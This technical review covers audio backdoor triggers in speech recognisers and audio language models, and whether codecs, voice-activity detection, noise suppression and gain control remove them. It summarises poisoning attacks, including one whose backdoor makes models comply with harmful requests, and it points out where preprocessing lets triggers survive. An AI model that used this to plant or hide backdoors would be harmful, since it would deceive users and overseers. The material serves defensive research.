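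Their main digital experiment provides a rough baseline: the six models averaged 82.6% with one training method and 82.1% with the other. Relative to 82.6%, the two telephone figures imply survival of about 0.97 or 0.73. These are estimates, because the models in the phone test may have been trained differently from those in the main experiment.

Some of this success may come from the trigger itself rather than the backdoor, because an average voice resembles many people. Before any poisoning, one model accepted the trigger for 52.2% of the customers and another for 64.1%, though the average over all six models was 20%. Guo and colleagues give no figure for unpoisoned models over the phone.

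The paper also doesn't name the codec or its bit rate. A mobile call in 2023 could have used AMR, AMR-WB or a newer speech codec, perhaps with a conversion between two of them. The calling phone may also have applied noise suppression and gain control. The test shows that a speech-like trigger can survive a real call when the attacker has prepared the training data for it. This is consistent with how AMR models speech. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the codec, and its result doesn't extend to clicks, faint perturbations or ultrasound.

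In a second experiment in the same paper, Guo and colleagues played the trigger to an iPhone 12 from up to one metre away, and most attack success rates were above 80%. The recordings may have been compressed unintentionally, because Apple's Voice Memos app stores compressed AAC by default, but Guo and colleagues don't say which app or file format they used.

### Backdoor studies that stop short of a codec

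Cai and colleagues claim "strong resilience to signal distortion and compression" for their 2026 modulation triggers, but they report no codec test. The only work they cite in that sentence is a 1931 article on radio modulation, which predates digital audio codecs by decades. The claim is untested but plausible for a slow change in loudness, since every codec described here has to reproduce the loudness of speech.

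Krčo and colleagues filtered audio to the telephone band but did not apply a codec. Xiong and colleagues mention an attack that uses audio compression as the trigger, but none of their four preprocessing tests includes a codec. Those tests were resampling to 8 kHz, removing everything above 3.4 kHz, randomly disturbing the phase, and applying random delay filters.

Two of those operations give some indication of how a codec might affect a delay trigger. After the 3.4 kHz filter, the attack success rate stayed above 96% on two speaker recognisers, but their clean accuracy collapsed to between 13% and 14%, which raises the same doubt as in the resampling test. The result for RawNet3 is more convincing because it kept a substantially higher clean accuracy, and the attack still succeeded 98.21% of the time. The trigger was centred at 4,000 Hz, above the cut-off, so the part of its delay that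 extends to lower frequencies seems to have been enough. Random phase disturbance made little difference on any of the three models, which suggests that a delay trigger could tolerate modest rounding errors, though a codec that replaces whole bands with noise would be a harsher test.

Image researchers have directly tested whether backdoors survive compression. JPEG, like MP3, converts its input into frequencies and rounds the less perceptible ones coarsely. *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) tested three ordinary triggers on small photographs. After JPEG compression, their attack success rates were 6.63%, 85.58% and 54.73%, while versions of the same triggers designed to withstand compression all had rates above 98%. On a dataset of faces, one of the resistant versions reached only 81.75%. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) found that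 attack success falls substantially as compression gets stronger, and also when only the high-frequency detail is removed from the triggered images.

The spread from 7% to 86% under the same codec is a reason to avoid general claims such as "MP3 stops backdoors". If audio triggers behave like image triggers, their survival depends as much on their design as on the codec. The percentages themselves don't apply to audio, because MP3 is designed to hide errors from hearing and JPEG from vision.

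### Adversarial audio through codecs

Early results on whether adversarial audio survives compression are mixed. *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2020) tested the idea that MP3 removes the inaudible ranges in which such noise lies, and Roh and colleagues summarise the result as a success for MP3. By contrast, *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022), which adds adversarial noise to spoken puzzles to confuse automated solvers, withstood MP3, AAC, Speex and Opus. A more recent attack on speech language models, *Never Stop Speaking* (2026), is less effective under lossy compression, though according to the paper, attackers could probably take the compression into account.

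Roh and colleagues built an attack that does so. They searched for a perturbation in the internal numbers of EnCodec, a neural codec, and not directly in the waveform. During the search they repeatedly passed the result through Opus at random bit rates. An attempt succeeded if the attacker's chosen text appeared word for word in the model's answer. For the model Qwen2.5-Omni, the success rates in percent were:

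| Task | Uncompressed | 16 kbps | 24 kbps | 32 kbps | 64 kbps | 128 kbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking agent | 82.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 62.0 | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| Job interview in English | 84.0 | 48.0 | 72.0 | 76.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| Detection of AI music | 95.0 | 22.5 | 35.0 | 47.5 | 87.5 | 92.5 |
| Copyright check | 100.0 | 28.9 | 46.7 | 64.4 | 93.3 | 100.0 |

Even this hardened perturbation lost at least half of its success on three of the four tasks at 16 kbps, but almost none at 128 kbps. When Roh and colleagues left the codec out of the search, the success rate on the AI-music task was 100% without compression and 0% at 32 kbps and below. Testing at a single bit rate can therefore make the same kind of attack look harmless or nearly perfect, depending on the rate chosen.

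The banking attack still succeeded 80% to 82% of the time after MP3 compression at 64 kbps or more, even though the search did not use MP3. After AAC compression, the success rate depended on the receiving model, at 54% to 66% on Qwen2.5-Omni but only 2% on Qwen2-Audio.

Their measurements of the perturbation itself are probably more useful for predicting what happens to a faint trigger, because they show the effect of the codec and not the model's response. The researchers compared the perturbation before and after Opus at 16 kbps, on a scale where 1 means the same shape and 0 means unrelated. The similarity was about 0.76 below 400 Hz and about 0.3 above 4 kHz. A faint trigger should likewise keep its shape much better at low frequencies.

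Roh and colleagues attribute their attack's success to this difference. The attack places 88.4% of its energy below 4 kHz, compared with 70.1% for a conventional waveform perturbation that they also trained against Opus. The conventional perturbation's success rate barely changed with bit rate, from 24% at 64 kbps to 26%, its highest, at 192 kbps, where Opus does little damage. This suggests it was already weak before compression. Their main comparison gives no uncompressed score for it, so the gap between the two attacks doesn't clearly show an effect of the codec.

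Prescott and colleagues compared conventional and neural codecs on perturbations designed only to make the transcript wrong. The attacker did not know about the codec. A lower word error rate means less of the attack remained, provided the codec did not damage the speech itself.

| Codec | Bit rate | Word error rate, Whisper | Word error rate, wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Uncompressed | 38.46% | 10.06% |
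| MP3 | 8 kbps | 19.59% | 17.51% |
| Opus | 4.5 kbps | 19.22% | 16.66% |
| EnCodec | 4.5 kbps | 10.53% | 5.67% |
| DAC | 4.5 kbps | 11.07% | 6.28% |
| Mimi | 4.4 kbps | 8.94% | 5.17% |

On clean, uncompressed speech, the error rate was 5.25% for Whisper and 3.94% for wav2vec 2.0. Error rates with the neural codecs were close to these. MP3 and Opus raised wav2vec 2.0's error rate above that of the attack alone, so at the bit rates tested they must have damaged the speech. The comparison puts Opus at a disadvantage, since its specification covers bit rates from 6 to 510 kbps.

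Prescott and colleagues then varied the number of codebooks. With very few, the neural codecs spoiled the speech, and with many, they let more of the perturbation through. A medium number looked best, but that advantage largely disappeared when the attacker took the codebooks into account during the search. A codec setting chosen by testing against unprepared attackers may therefore offer no special protection against prepared ones.

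Adversarial results could make backdoors look more fragile than they are. An adversarial perturbation exploits a weakness in an unmodified model and depends heavily on its exact pattern. In Prescott and colleagues' experiment, random noise left Whisper's error rate at 5.21%, compared with 38.46% for an optimised pattern of the same maximum size. Rounding easily disrupts such a pattern. A backdoored model has been trained to respond to its trigger, so it may recognise a rough copy. When Xiong and colleagues added background noise 20 decibels below the speech, their delay trigger still worked 99.1% of the time, although clean accuracy dropped from 98.9% to 81.7%. This only suggests that the trigger might survive a codec, because codec errors differ from background noise.

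### Why watermark results may not carry over

An audio watermark is a hidden signal that marks a recording's origin and that a special decoder can read. Researchers routinely test watermarks against codecs. *VocBulwark* (2026), for example, tests its speech watermark against MP3, Opus, EnCodec at 3, 6, 12 and 24 kbps, and TiCodec, another neural codec, at 4 kbps. No audio backdoor study discussed here has tested a trigger over a comparable range. Other neural processing can also harm watermarks; Prescott and colleagues cite earlier work in which voice conversion disrupted a neural watermark but left the words intact.

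A watermark that survives a codec is only weak evidence that an equally faint trigger would still activate a backdoor, because watermark decoders and backdoored models are trained differently. Developers commonly train a watermark decoder on compressed and otherwise distorted copies, so it learns to find the mark in damaged audio. Finding the mark is its only task, and it can combine faint traces from the whole recording. A backdoored model learns its trigger as a by-product of learning to recognise speech or speakers. If all the poisoned recordings were uncompressed, its training included no examples of the trigger after Opus compression.

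Watermark results can also understate how well a trigger survives, because a watermark often carries a message of several bits, while a trigger only has to produce one response. Suppose each bit of a 16-bit message has a 90% chance of being read correctly after a codec. If the errors are independent and the decoder has no error correction, the whole message comes through only 0.9¹⁶ = 18.5% of the time. The mark is still plainly present, so a model that had learned to react to its presence could do so almost every time.

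A watermark decoder and a speech model may not receive the same signal. The decoder can work on the full waveform at its original sampling rate, while many speech models receive only log-mel features computed from 16 kHz audio. A mark at 10 kHz could therefore survive a high-rate codec and be detected by the decoder, but never reach such a model.

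## Does voice-activity detection cut triggers out?

Voice-activity detection (VAD) can remove a trigger that lies in a pause or at the edge of a recording if the software deletes whatever it marks as non-speech. It can't cut out a trigger that overlaps a word without cutting the word too, and it leaves most properties of a voice in place. Researchers have measured the effect of VAD on backdoored models more directly than the effect of codecs. Two studies ran Silero VAD in front of poisoned models and counted how often the attack still worked. The results depended on the trigger and the model, and in one study also on the trigger's position and the detector's settings.

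### From scores to cuts

Silero VAD is a neural network of about two megabytes. According to the Silero Team's *Silero VAD* (2024), its training data covered more than 6,000 languages, and it scores a chunk of audio in under a millisecond. Other software adds its own rules for turning those scores into cuts. Praat's *speech activity detection with Silero VAD* (2026), a manual page for a program that phoneticians use, describes one set of rules with these standard values:

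1. The program resamples the sound to 16 kHz and splits it into chunks of 512 samples, or 32 milliseconds.
2. The network gives each chunk a probability that it contains speech.
3. A stretch of speech begins at the first chunk that scores above 0.5.
4. The stretch ends only when the scores have stayed below 0.35 for at least 0.1 seconds.
5. The program discards stretches shorter than 0.25 seconds and joins stretches less than 0.2 seconds apart.
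6. It extends each remaining stretch by a margin of 0.03 seconds on both sides.

Before Praat transcribes a recording, it removes everything outside these stretches. The lower threshold in step 4 keeps a soft consonant from splitting a word, and the margin preserves quiet beginnings and endings. Both also preserve a trigger that is close enough to speech.

The score of a chunk doesn't depend on that chunk alone. The network carries an internal state s from one chunk to the next, so for chunk number t it computes

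(pₜ, sₜ) = f(xₜ, sₜ₋₁)

where x is the audio in the chunk and p is the speech probability. The same car horn can therefore score higher after a sentence than after silence.

### A click in three places

If the network correctly classifies a 20-millisecond click as non-speech, the click may still reach the model, depending on its position and on the rules applied to the network's output. faster-whisper, a widely used library for running Whisper, includes Silero VAD as an option that is off by default. Its default rules are much more cautious about cutting audio than Praat's. They end a stretch of speech only after 2 seconds of non-speech, and then keep a margin of 0.4 seconds.

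Voice-activity detection keeps a click inside a word because its chunk also contains speech. Even if the click briefly lowered the speech score, the dip would be far too short to end the stretch of detected speech.

A click 50 milliseconds after the last word stays as well, because it lies well within the 0.4-second margin.

Whether the library removes a click 1 second after the speaker stops talking depends on how long the pause lasts. If it lasts at least 2 seconds, the library places the end of the speech where the score first fell and adds 0.4 seconds. This removes the click, which comes about 0.6 seconds after the cut. If the speaker resumes after 1.5 seconds, or the recording stops there, the library doesn't end the speech segment at the pause, so it keeps the whole pause, including the click.

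| | faster-whisper | Praat |
|---|---|---|
| Non-speech needed to end a stretch | 2 s | 0.1 s |
| Margin on each side | 0.4 s | 0.03 s |
| Click inside a word | Kept | Kept |
| Click 50 ms after the last word | Kept | Partly or wholly cut |
| Click 1 s after the last word | Cut if at least 2 s of non-speech follow the word | Cut |

Praat's result for the middle click is uncertain because a stretch of speech can only end at a chunk boundary. That boundary may fall up to 32 milliseconds after the word, and the 30-millisecond margin then puts the cut 30 to 62 milliseconds after it. If the network's internal state keeps the score up for another chunk, the whole click could remain in the audio.

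If the network does mistake the click for speech, Praat would still discard an isolated click, because the stretch marked as speech would be shorter than 0.25 seconds. By default, faster-whisper has no minimum length, so it would keep the click, restart its 2-second count and keep the pause before the click.

These rules treat the two ends of a recording differently. A click 1 second before the first word is outside the margin in both programs, and no waiting period protects it. A click 1 second after the last word may survive in faster-whisper. Faster-whisper's default settings can't remove anything after the word in the one-second clips common in keyword experiments. These conclusions come from the programs' rules, not from measurements on a backdoored model.

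### Horns, alarms and finger snaps on Whisper

In *Hidden in Plain Sound*, Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta (2024) tested VAD as a defence for a voice-controlled vehicle in a robotics laboratory. The victim fine-tunes Whisper Tiny (39 million parameters) on a downloaded set of spoken commands. Seven people recorded 100 commands each, and the researchers added copies with background noise to make the dataset useful enough to attract downloads.

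They used five triggers, each an everyday sound placed before or after the speech and never on top of it:

| Trigger | Length | Phrase the attacker wants in the VAD test |
|---|---|---|
| Finger snap | Well under 0.5 s | "Reboot" |
| Car horn | 0.5 to 1 s | "Shut down" |
| Forklift reversing alarm, two beeps | About 1.5 s | "Turn left" |
| Forklift reversing alarm, three beeps | About 2 s | "Hey RV, stop" |
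| Hydraulic lift | 2 to 3 s | "Move forward and stop" |

Without VAD, triggers attached to speech had an attack success rate approaching 90% when 5% of the training data was poisoned. Poisoning changed the word error rate by less than half a percentage point. The hydraulic lift trigger was weaker on its own, at barely 60%, possibly because it resembled the background noise in the training data.

For the VAD test, Bartolini and colleagues poisoned 2% of the data and trained each of the five models in the table five times. Their procedure scored each chunk, dropped every chunk below a threshold and joined the rest, without the kind of margins and waiting periods described above. They tried thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and chunks of 512 and 1,024 samples. They also turned the volume down before scoring and restored it afterwards, because in early trials this had lowered the scores of non-speech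 but hardly changed those of speech. They used three volume settings, which gave 18 combinations in total.

A higher threshold lowered the attack success rate in every experiment. Finger snaps and the hydraulic lift almost stopped working as triggers at all three thresholds. The horn and the two alarms were harder to remove, especially when they came after speech or when people were talking unintelligibly in the background. In the worst case, a car horn after speech, the attack success rate fell only from about 90% to about 60%. The 60% is an average over several volume and chunk settings, so the attack may have succeeded more often with some combinations.

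Bartolini and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because Silero's speech score for each chunk also depends on earlier chunks. A long sentence raises the score, and a short, sudden sound may not lower it quickly enough, so parts of the trigger remain. When the trigger comes first, no earlier speech has raised the score. Background talk could also keep parts of the trigger in the audio, because the chunks that contain the trigger contain voices too.

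This explanation fits the effect of position, but it doesn't explain why VAD almost eliminated the finger snap, which was the shortest trigger and so gave the score the least time to fall. The kind of sound probably matters as well. Horns and reversing alarms have steady tones, as vowels do, while a snap is a short burst of noise. Bartolini and colleagues didn't test either explanation, though they could have tested the first by clearing the network's memory just before the trigger. Their comparison between positions is more reliable than their comparison between sounds, because it used the same models, whereas each sound had its own model and target phrase.

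Turning the volume down further made most triggers less effective. It made finger snaps after speech more effective, though still much less effective than without VAD, and this increase remains unexplained.

The defence made speech recognition less accurate for ordinary users. The word error rate on clean commands rose from about 1% without VAD to as much as 9.5% with the most aggressive filtering. Bartolini and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.7, chunks of 512 samples and a moderate volume reduction, which gave a word error rate of 4%, still about four times the rate without VAD. Many of the added errors may come from dropping low-scoring chunks without keeping a margin around speech, which would remove the soft edges of words along with the triggers. Adding a margin should reduce the errors, but it would also let through any trigger close to a word. A library with wide default margins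 would therefore probably provide less protection against these triggers than the published results suggest.

### Triggers in the way a person speaks

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in the Noise*, tested Silero VAD against a wider range of triggers. They attacked three audio language models that should refuse harmful requests, such as for help with fraud. The backdoor makes the models comply when a request has a particular speaking speed, emotion, accent or background noise. They put triggers into 5% of the training data drawn from their own set of harmful requests.

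The attack success rates before and after VAD, in percent, were:

| Trigger | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | MiniCPM-o | Average | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 100 → 55 | 100 → 95 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 83.3 | 0.83 |
| Emotion | 100 → 35 | 100 → 97.9 | 100 → 96 | 100 → 76.3 | 0.76 |
| Accent | 34.3 → 15 | 40.7 → 42.2 | 78.2 → 68 | 51.1 → 41.7 | 0.82 |
| Noise | 82 → 3 | 98 → 0 | 86 → 1 | 88.7 → 1.3 | 0.01 |

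A loudness trigger barely worked without VAD, so its result can't be used to judge whether triggers survive VAD. For the four triggers in the table, the models still refused at least 93% of trigger-free harmful requests after VAD, so VAD itself had not broken their refusals.

Speed, emotion and accent are features of the speech itself, so most of each trigger should remain after VAD removes the pauses. The results for Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o are consistent with this, but on Qwen2-Audio, VAD roughly halved the success of the speed and accent triggers and reduced the success of the emotion trigger by about two thirds.

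If all three models received the same processed clips, the VAD can't have deleted the speed and emotion triggers, because the other two models still responded to them almost every time. Qwen2-Audio may have relied more on pauses, which tend to be longer in slow or sad speech. Deleting pauses also shortens the recording. The model may equally have been more sensitive to the abrupt joins that deletion leaves. Lin and colleagues didn't investigate the difference.

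The noise result is harder to explain. Lin and colleagues give a formula that adds the noise to the speech, so a program that only cuts out chunks of audio would leave the noise under the words. They describe Silero VAD as a defence that removes background noise and isolates speech, but the network only outputs scores, and suppressing noise under speech requires a different tool.

Perhaps the models had learned to respond to the noise in the pauses, where no speech covers it, and VAD removed that part. The noise may also have continued before and after the speech, or the defence may have included other cleaning. The near-zero rates are good evidence that this pipeline stopped this trigger, but not that VAD generally removes noise that overlaps speech. The same detector did much worse in Bartolini and colleagues' test, where the horn and alarms did not overlap the main speaker.

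Other triggers that are themselves speech should also pass through VAD, because a detector that deleted them would also delete ordinary speech. Examples include the synthetic voice that Guo and colleagues used over the telephone and the natural voice of one actor in Krčo and colleagues' attack. Neither study tested its trigger against VAD.

### A trigger made of silence

If VAD deletes silence, it should defend against a trigger made of silence. *Evil Operation* (Ye and colleagues, 2023), an alternative version of their paper on speaker recognisers mentioned earlier, describes PaddingBack, an attack that uses such a trigger. It adds 600 samples (37.5 milliseconds at 16 kHz) to the end of a recording. One version adds zeros, which are digital silence, and another uses wrap padding, which repeats the beginning of the clip. The silent version had attack success rates between 99.44% and 99.87%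 across the two speaker recognisers and two datasets.

Ye and colleagues report that two VAD tools, Silero VAD and pyvad, could not identify the change, and they present this as resistance to a defence. Their evidence is plots of the detectors' output for two speech clips, and they give no attack success rate for recordings that VAD had trimmed. They also call the tested attack "PhaseBack-C", which matches neither version of PaddingBack, so it is unclear which version the plots show.

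Bartolini and colleagues object that Ye and colleagues give very little information about how they configured VAD and mention no experiments with the threshold, chunk size or volume. They therefore assume that Ye and colleagues used the tools' default settings. Because tuning made a large difference in their own experiments, they argue that this evidence is not enough to dismiss VAD.

The objection is reasonable, but tuning the threshold or volume would probably matter less here than it did for car horns, because digital silence should already score very low. For a trigger this short, the waiting period and the margin are likely to matter more. The *silero vad* documentation gives defaults of 100 milliseconds for the waiting period and 30 milliseconds for the margin, the same as Praat's. If a clip stops right after the last word, 37.5 milliseconds of added silence is too short to end the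 stretch of speech, and the detector keeps everything up to the end of the file. If the clip already ends with half a second of quiet, the detector cuts shortly after the last word and removes the added silence too, which would make the triggered and clean versions practically identical.

The same detector could thus keep PaddingBack's trigger in one recording and delete it in another. With faster-whisper's 2-second waiting period, the detector would nearly always keep the trigger. A procedure like Bartolini and colleagues', which drops every low-scoring chunk, would probably delete most of it. These are predictions from the rules. Testing them would require trimming triggered clips, running them through the backdoored model and counting how many still produce the attacker's output. Detection plots can't replace that count, because a detector can cut silence without recognising it as suspicious.

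### VAD that deletes nothing

Many voice assistants use VAD only to detect when a person starts and finishes speaking. The Silero Team's example notebook has code that does this on an audio stream, reporting when speech starts and ends without altering the audio. It also has code that joins the speech chunks into a new file and leaves out everything else.

Pipecat, a software framework for voice agents, runs Silero VAD on live audio and is set to reset the network's internal state every five seconds. If Bartolini and colleagues are right about the role of context, these resets could make the same trigger easier or harder to detect depending on when it arrives. In a version of its *VAD Silero* documentation now marked as deprecated, the speech technology company Sestek describes a detector that signals the start of speech when the score exceeds 0.9, then rewinds through a buffer of earlier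 audio.

If a system of this kind passes the whole turn to the model, VAD doesn't remove clicks from the pauses between words. A click 50 milliseconds after the last word would normally reach the model too, because the system ends the turn only after some silence. A click 1 second after the last word would reach the model only if the turn hadn't ended yet. A detector that deletes non-speech could remove the same click, even if the network gave it the same score.

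Voice-activity detection can block a trigger played on its own. If the detector doesn't classify the sound of a hydraulic lift as speech, the sound doesn't start a turn, and a system that forwards only turns sends nothing to the model. But if the lift runs while someone is giving a command, its sound would reach the model along with the command.

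## Do noise suppression and gain control weaken triggers?

A noise suppressor should weaken a long, steady trigger in the pauses between words, but it may let a loud click through, and it will barely reduce a faint sound beneath loud speech. Automatic gain control should undo a fixed change in volume, and it can flatten a slow loudness pattern if it reacts quickly enough. Most of this is inference from signal processing. Searches of preprints found no study that ran a standard suppressor, such as WebRTC's, RNNoise or DeepFilterNet, on a backdoor trigger. The closest measurements come from *SpeechGuard*, whose filter was trained on examples of the triggers it removed.

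### One gain for each cell

A classical suppressor splits every frame of audio into narrow frequency bands. One band in one frame is a time-frequency cell. The suppressor multiplies each cell by a gain between 0 and 1, then turns the cells back into a waveform. A common rule is the Wiener gain,

G = ξ ÷ (1 + ξ)

where ξ is the estimated speech power in the cell divided by the estimated noise power. If speech is nine times as strong as noise, the gain is 0.9. If the two are equal, it is 0.5.

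The suppressor receives only the mixture, so it has to estimate both powers. It typically takes the noise power from pauses, or from the lowest level in the last second or so, and counts anything above that as speech. A sound therefore counts as noise mainly because it has been there for a while. Here are four cases, with invented powers except for the 22 decibels in the last row:

| Sound in the cell | Total power | Noise estimate | ξ | Gain |
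|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady tone in a pause, after a few seconds | 100 | 99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| The same tone under loud speech | 10,100 | 100 | 100 | 0.99 |
| Loud click in a pause | 1,000 | 1 | 999 | 0.999 |
| Trigger 22 decibels below the speech | 159 | 1 | 158 | 0.994 |

The steady tone almost disappears from the pauses in speech but returns whenever loud speech falls in the same time-frequency cell. A short beep would survive better than a long tone because it ends before the noise estimate can adapt to it.

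The click gets through because it resembles the start of a word. Many suppressors smooth the ratio ξ over time, giving each new frame a weight of only about 2%. This lowers ξ for the click from 999 to about 20, but the gain is still 0.95. Smoothing weakens a faint click much more, lowering the gain from 0.9 to 0.15 for a click with a power of 10. Some calling software also has a separate detector for keyboard noise, which might catch the typewriter click that Fortier and colleagues used as a trigger.

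The last row uses the loudness limit from *GhostWord* (Nafez, Kiani Feriz and colleagues, 2026). The attack adds about 400 milliseconds of noise over one spoken word, at least 22 decibels below it, and the poisoned model writes the attacker's word instead. Even if a suppressor correctly identified all of this trigger as noise, it would reduce the trigger's amplitude by only 0.6% in a cell where the trigger is 22 decibels below the speech. It would also reduce the speech in that cell by the same proportion, so the trigger would stay just as strong relative to the speech.

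The 22 decibels are an average over the word, however, and many cells contain almost no speech. The trigger could be stronger than the speech in those cells, and a suppressor that classified it as noise would remove it. A classical suppressor probably wouldn't classify it as noise, because 400 milliseconds is short compared with the time over which it estimates the background.

Nafez and colleagues tested their triggered clips after MP3 compression at 16 kbps, but did not test a noise suppressor. On Whisper Small, compression reduced the attack success rate from 90.8% to 61.1%, or 0.67 of its original value, while the word error rate on clean speech changed only from 15.2% to 15.0%. MP3 may weaken this kind of trigger more than a suppressor would, because it can round away a faint sound that a suppressor would scale along with the speech.

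Many suppressors change only the magnitude of each time-frequency cell and reuse the original phase, so a phase or delay trigger should survive wherever speech is strong. This is an inference too, because Xiong and colleagues did not include a suppressor in their preprocessing tests. The inference wouldn't hold for DeepFilterNet, which also alters the phase.

The effect of weakening a trigger depends on the model. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026) reports that attacks became less effective as the trigger got quieter relative to the speech, although the loudness varied in training as well as in use. The same paper also tested a backdoor that responded only to a beep followed by a bark. A noise suppressor that removed only the beep might stop such an attack.

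### Suppressors that redraw speech

Neural suppressors learn to recognize speech from pairs of noisy and clean recordings. Some still compute gains, such as RNNoise, which produces 22 per frame, one for each broad frequency band. Because such a network responds to a sound's pattern rather than how long it has lasted, it could remove a click that a classical suppressor keeps. But a gain scales everything in its band equally, so it can't separate a trigger from speech in the same band.

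Generative noise suppressors can weaken triggers. *Ouroboros* distinguishes enhancers that predict a mask or a clean spectrum from those that model clean speech and produce a new signal. A generative system could omit a faint trigger even beneath a loud word, because nothing forces it to copy the contents of each time-frequency cell. It might also fail to reproduce the exact timing that a delay trigger depends on. The speaker's pitch and pace should mostly survive, since users expect to hear the same person.

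*Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech* (2025), which studies speech impaired by poor muscle control, warns that generative enhancement may confuse speech sounds or add speech-like artefacts. A natural voice used as a trigger could lose some of its cues this way. Krčo and colleagues argue that triggers made from properties of speech withstand input filters, but their own telephone-band result casts doubt on this as a general rule.

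Neural suppressors also react unpredictably to some faint sounds. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) made four of them output unintelligible speech by adding noise that listeners generally could not hear. They optimised the noise against each suppressor, and it mostly didn't work on others, so an ordinary trigger is unlikely to do this by accident. Still, the result shows that neural suppressors don't always ignore sounds people can't hear.

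### A mask that has learned the trigger

*SpeechGuard*, a 2024 conference paper whose accepted manuscript was posted as a preprint in July 2026, defends small keyword recognisers in two stages. The first stage, detection, mixes each incoming clip with other recordings and checks whether the model's answer changes. A clip that keeps producing the same answer probably contains a trigger, and only these suspicious clips go on to the second stage, purification.

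For purification, a neural network looks at five neighbouring frames and estimates a mask. The target value is 1 for a cell in which the speech is stronger than the trigger and 0 for any other cell:

M = 1 if speech power > trigger power, otherwise 0

The software multiplies the cells by the estimated mask and rebuilds the waveform with the original phase. The experiments covered two models, two datasets of spoken words or digits, and three triggers. The ranges below, in percent, cover the four combinations of model and dataset:

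| Trigger | Attack success rate before | After | Clean accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 97.95–99.91 | 0.76–2.91 | 92.17–99.97 | 60.42–85.87 |
| Environmental noise, such as a whistle | 98.76–99.98 | 0.35–6.46 | 93.40–99.95 | 85.64–92.87 |
| 6 kHz pulse | 99.10–99.94 | 1.08–9.38 | 95.68–99.92 | 90.87–95.05 |

(The paper calls the 6 kHz pulse ultrasonic, but most people can hear that frequency.)

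The mask stopped all three triggers, but it also reduced clean accuracy, because deleting the noisy cells deletes the speech in them. Clean accuracy fell by 0.63 to 9.05 points with the pulse, which occupies few cells, and by 14.10 to 36.46 points with random noise, which spreads over many.

*SpeechGuard* treats an attack success rate below 10% as equivalent to guessing among ten words, but in the 9.38% case the model wasn't guessing, because it classified 91.32% of the purified clips correctly. If its errors had been spread evenly over the nine wrong words, it would have chosen the attacker's word about 1% of the time. Either part of the trigger survived purification, or the test included clips in which the speaker really said the attacker's word. The second explanation is plausible because the two percentages add up to more than 100.

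The figures also leave out triggered clips that the detector misses. When set to reject 1% of clean clips, the detector missed 0% to 16.10% of triggered ones. The worst case was environmental noise on one of the models. If the missed clips in that case succeeded at the usual rate, the attack success rate against the whole defence would be about 17%.

An ordinary suppressor would probably do worse than this mask. The network trained on 100 clips that the detector had flagged, with target masks computed by comparing them with clean speech. It had therefore practised on the trigger it was meant to remove. A standard suppressor has no such examples. The paper also tried a soft mask,

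M = (speech power ÷ (speech power + trigger power))^β

which is the Wiener gain when β = 1. It removed the triggers less thoroughly than the 0-or-1 mask and gave lower accuracy on purified clips, apparently because the models responded to the traces that remained. This is the best available evidence on how a Wiener-style gain affects added triggers, and it suggests that turning a trigger down is less effective than deleting its cells.

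*Ouroboros* tested a Wiener filter only against its own attack, which uses clean speech as the trigger. The filter reduced the attack success rate from 99.39% to 44.42% and lowered a standard speech-quality score by about 4%. The attack adds no sound for the filter to remove, so the filter probably worked by making the speech slightly less clean. The result is therefore weak evidence about triggers that add clicks, tones or faint noise.

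### What suppression does to clean speech

Noise suppression can make a speech recogniser less accurate even when the recording has no added noise. *When De-noising Hurts* (Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues, 2025), a technical report from the health company EkaCare, tested a neural suppressor called MetricGAN+ on 500 mock medical consultations. It compared the word error rates of four recognisers with and without suppression, on the original recordings and under nine noise conditions. Suppression raised the error rate in all 40 comparisons, by 1.32 to 3.19 percentage points on the original recordings. With background noise 10 decibels below the speech, it raised Whisper's error rate from 8.82% to 25.83%.

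The suppressor was optimised for how speech sounds to people, while the recognisers had mostly learned to cope with noise from large, varied training sets. Chondhekar and colleagues suggest that the suppressor removed detail the recognisers needed. They tested only one suppressor, and others have improved recognition. *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* (2026) cites an earlier denoiser that cut word errors by more than 30% on CHiME-4, a benchmark of noisy speech.

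If an attack counts as successful only when the model writes an exact word or sentence, wrong or extra words in the transcript could lower the attack success rate while the trigger is still in the audio. *Too Good to Be True* (2026) tested recognisers on enhanced speech and found that most mistakes replaced one word with another, probably because similar sounds got confused. Whisper also sometimes repeated itself in loops, adding so many words that its accuracy score fell as low as −2,061%. To notice when such errors are lowering the success rate, a tester needs the word error rate on clean clips processed by the same suppressor.

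### How quickly gain control reacts

Automatic gain control measures the recent loudness of the signal and turns the volume up or down towards a target. In decibels, a simple version is

output level = input level − recent average level + target level

The time constant τ measures how quickly the average follows a change. After a sudden jump in loudness, the control makes about 63% of its correction within time τ. A fast control might have a time constant of a tenth of a second, and a slow one several seconds.

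A loudness pattern survives if it changes faster than the average can follow. For a regular rise and fall that repeats f times per second, the part of the swing that remains is

2πfτ ÷ √(1 + (2πfτ)²)

Real gain controls often respond faster to loud sounds than to quiet ones, limit how far they raise the volume, and hold the gain steady during pauses to avoid amplifying background noise.

### Loudness and frequency patterns

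The modulation attack by Cai and colleagues from 2026 includes a trigger of exactly this kind. It multiplies the speech by

A(t) = 1.15 + 0.85 sin(2π · 3t ÷ T)

where T is the length of the utterance. The amplitude swings between 0.3 and 2.0 times its original value, three times per utterance, which is a range of 16.5 decibels. Even so, 30 volunteers judged 96.6% of the samples they heard to be natural.

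With 5% of the training data poisoned, the loudness trigger had attack success rates of 94.76% to 97.98% across four speaker recognisers and two datasets. A companion trigger based on frequency had rates of 97.05% to 99.23%. When the researchers played the clips through a computer speaker in an ordinary room, the rates averaged 81% for loudness and 83% for frequency, about 0.84 times the digital rates.

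They report no test of gain control. The formula above gives a prediction for the loudness trigger:

| Time constant | Swing left in a 3-second utterance | Swing left in a 12-second utterance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 8.8 dB | 2.6 dB |
| 1 s | 16.3 dB | 13.9 dB |
| 10 s | 16.5 dB | 16.4 dB |

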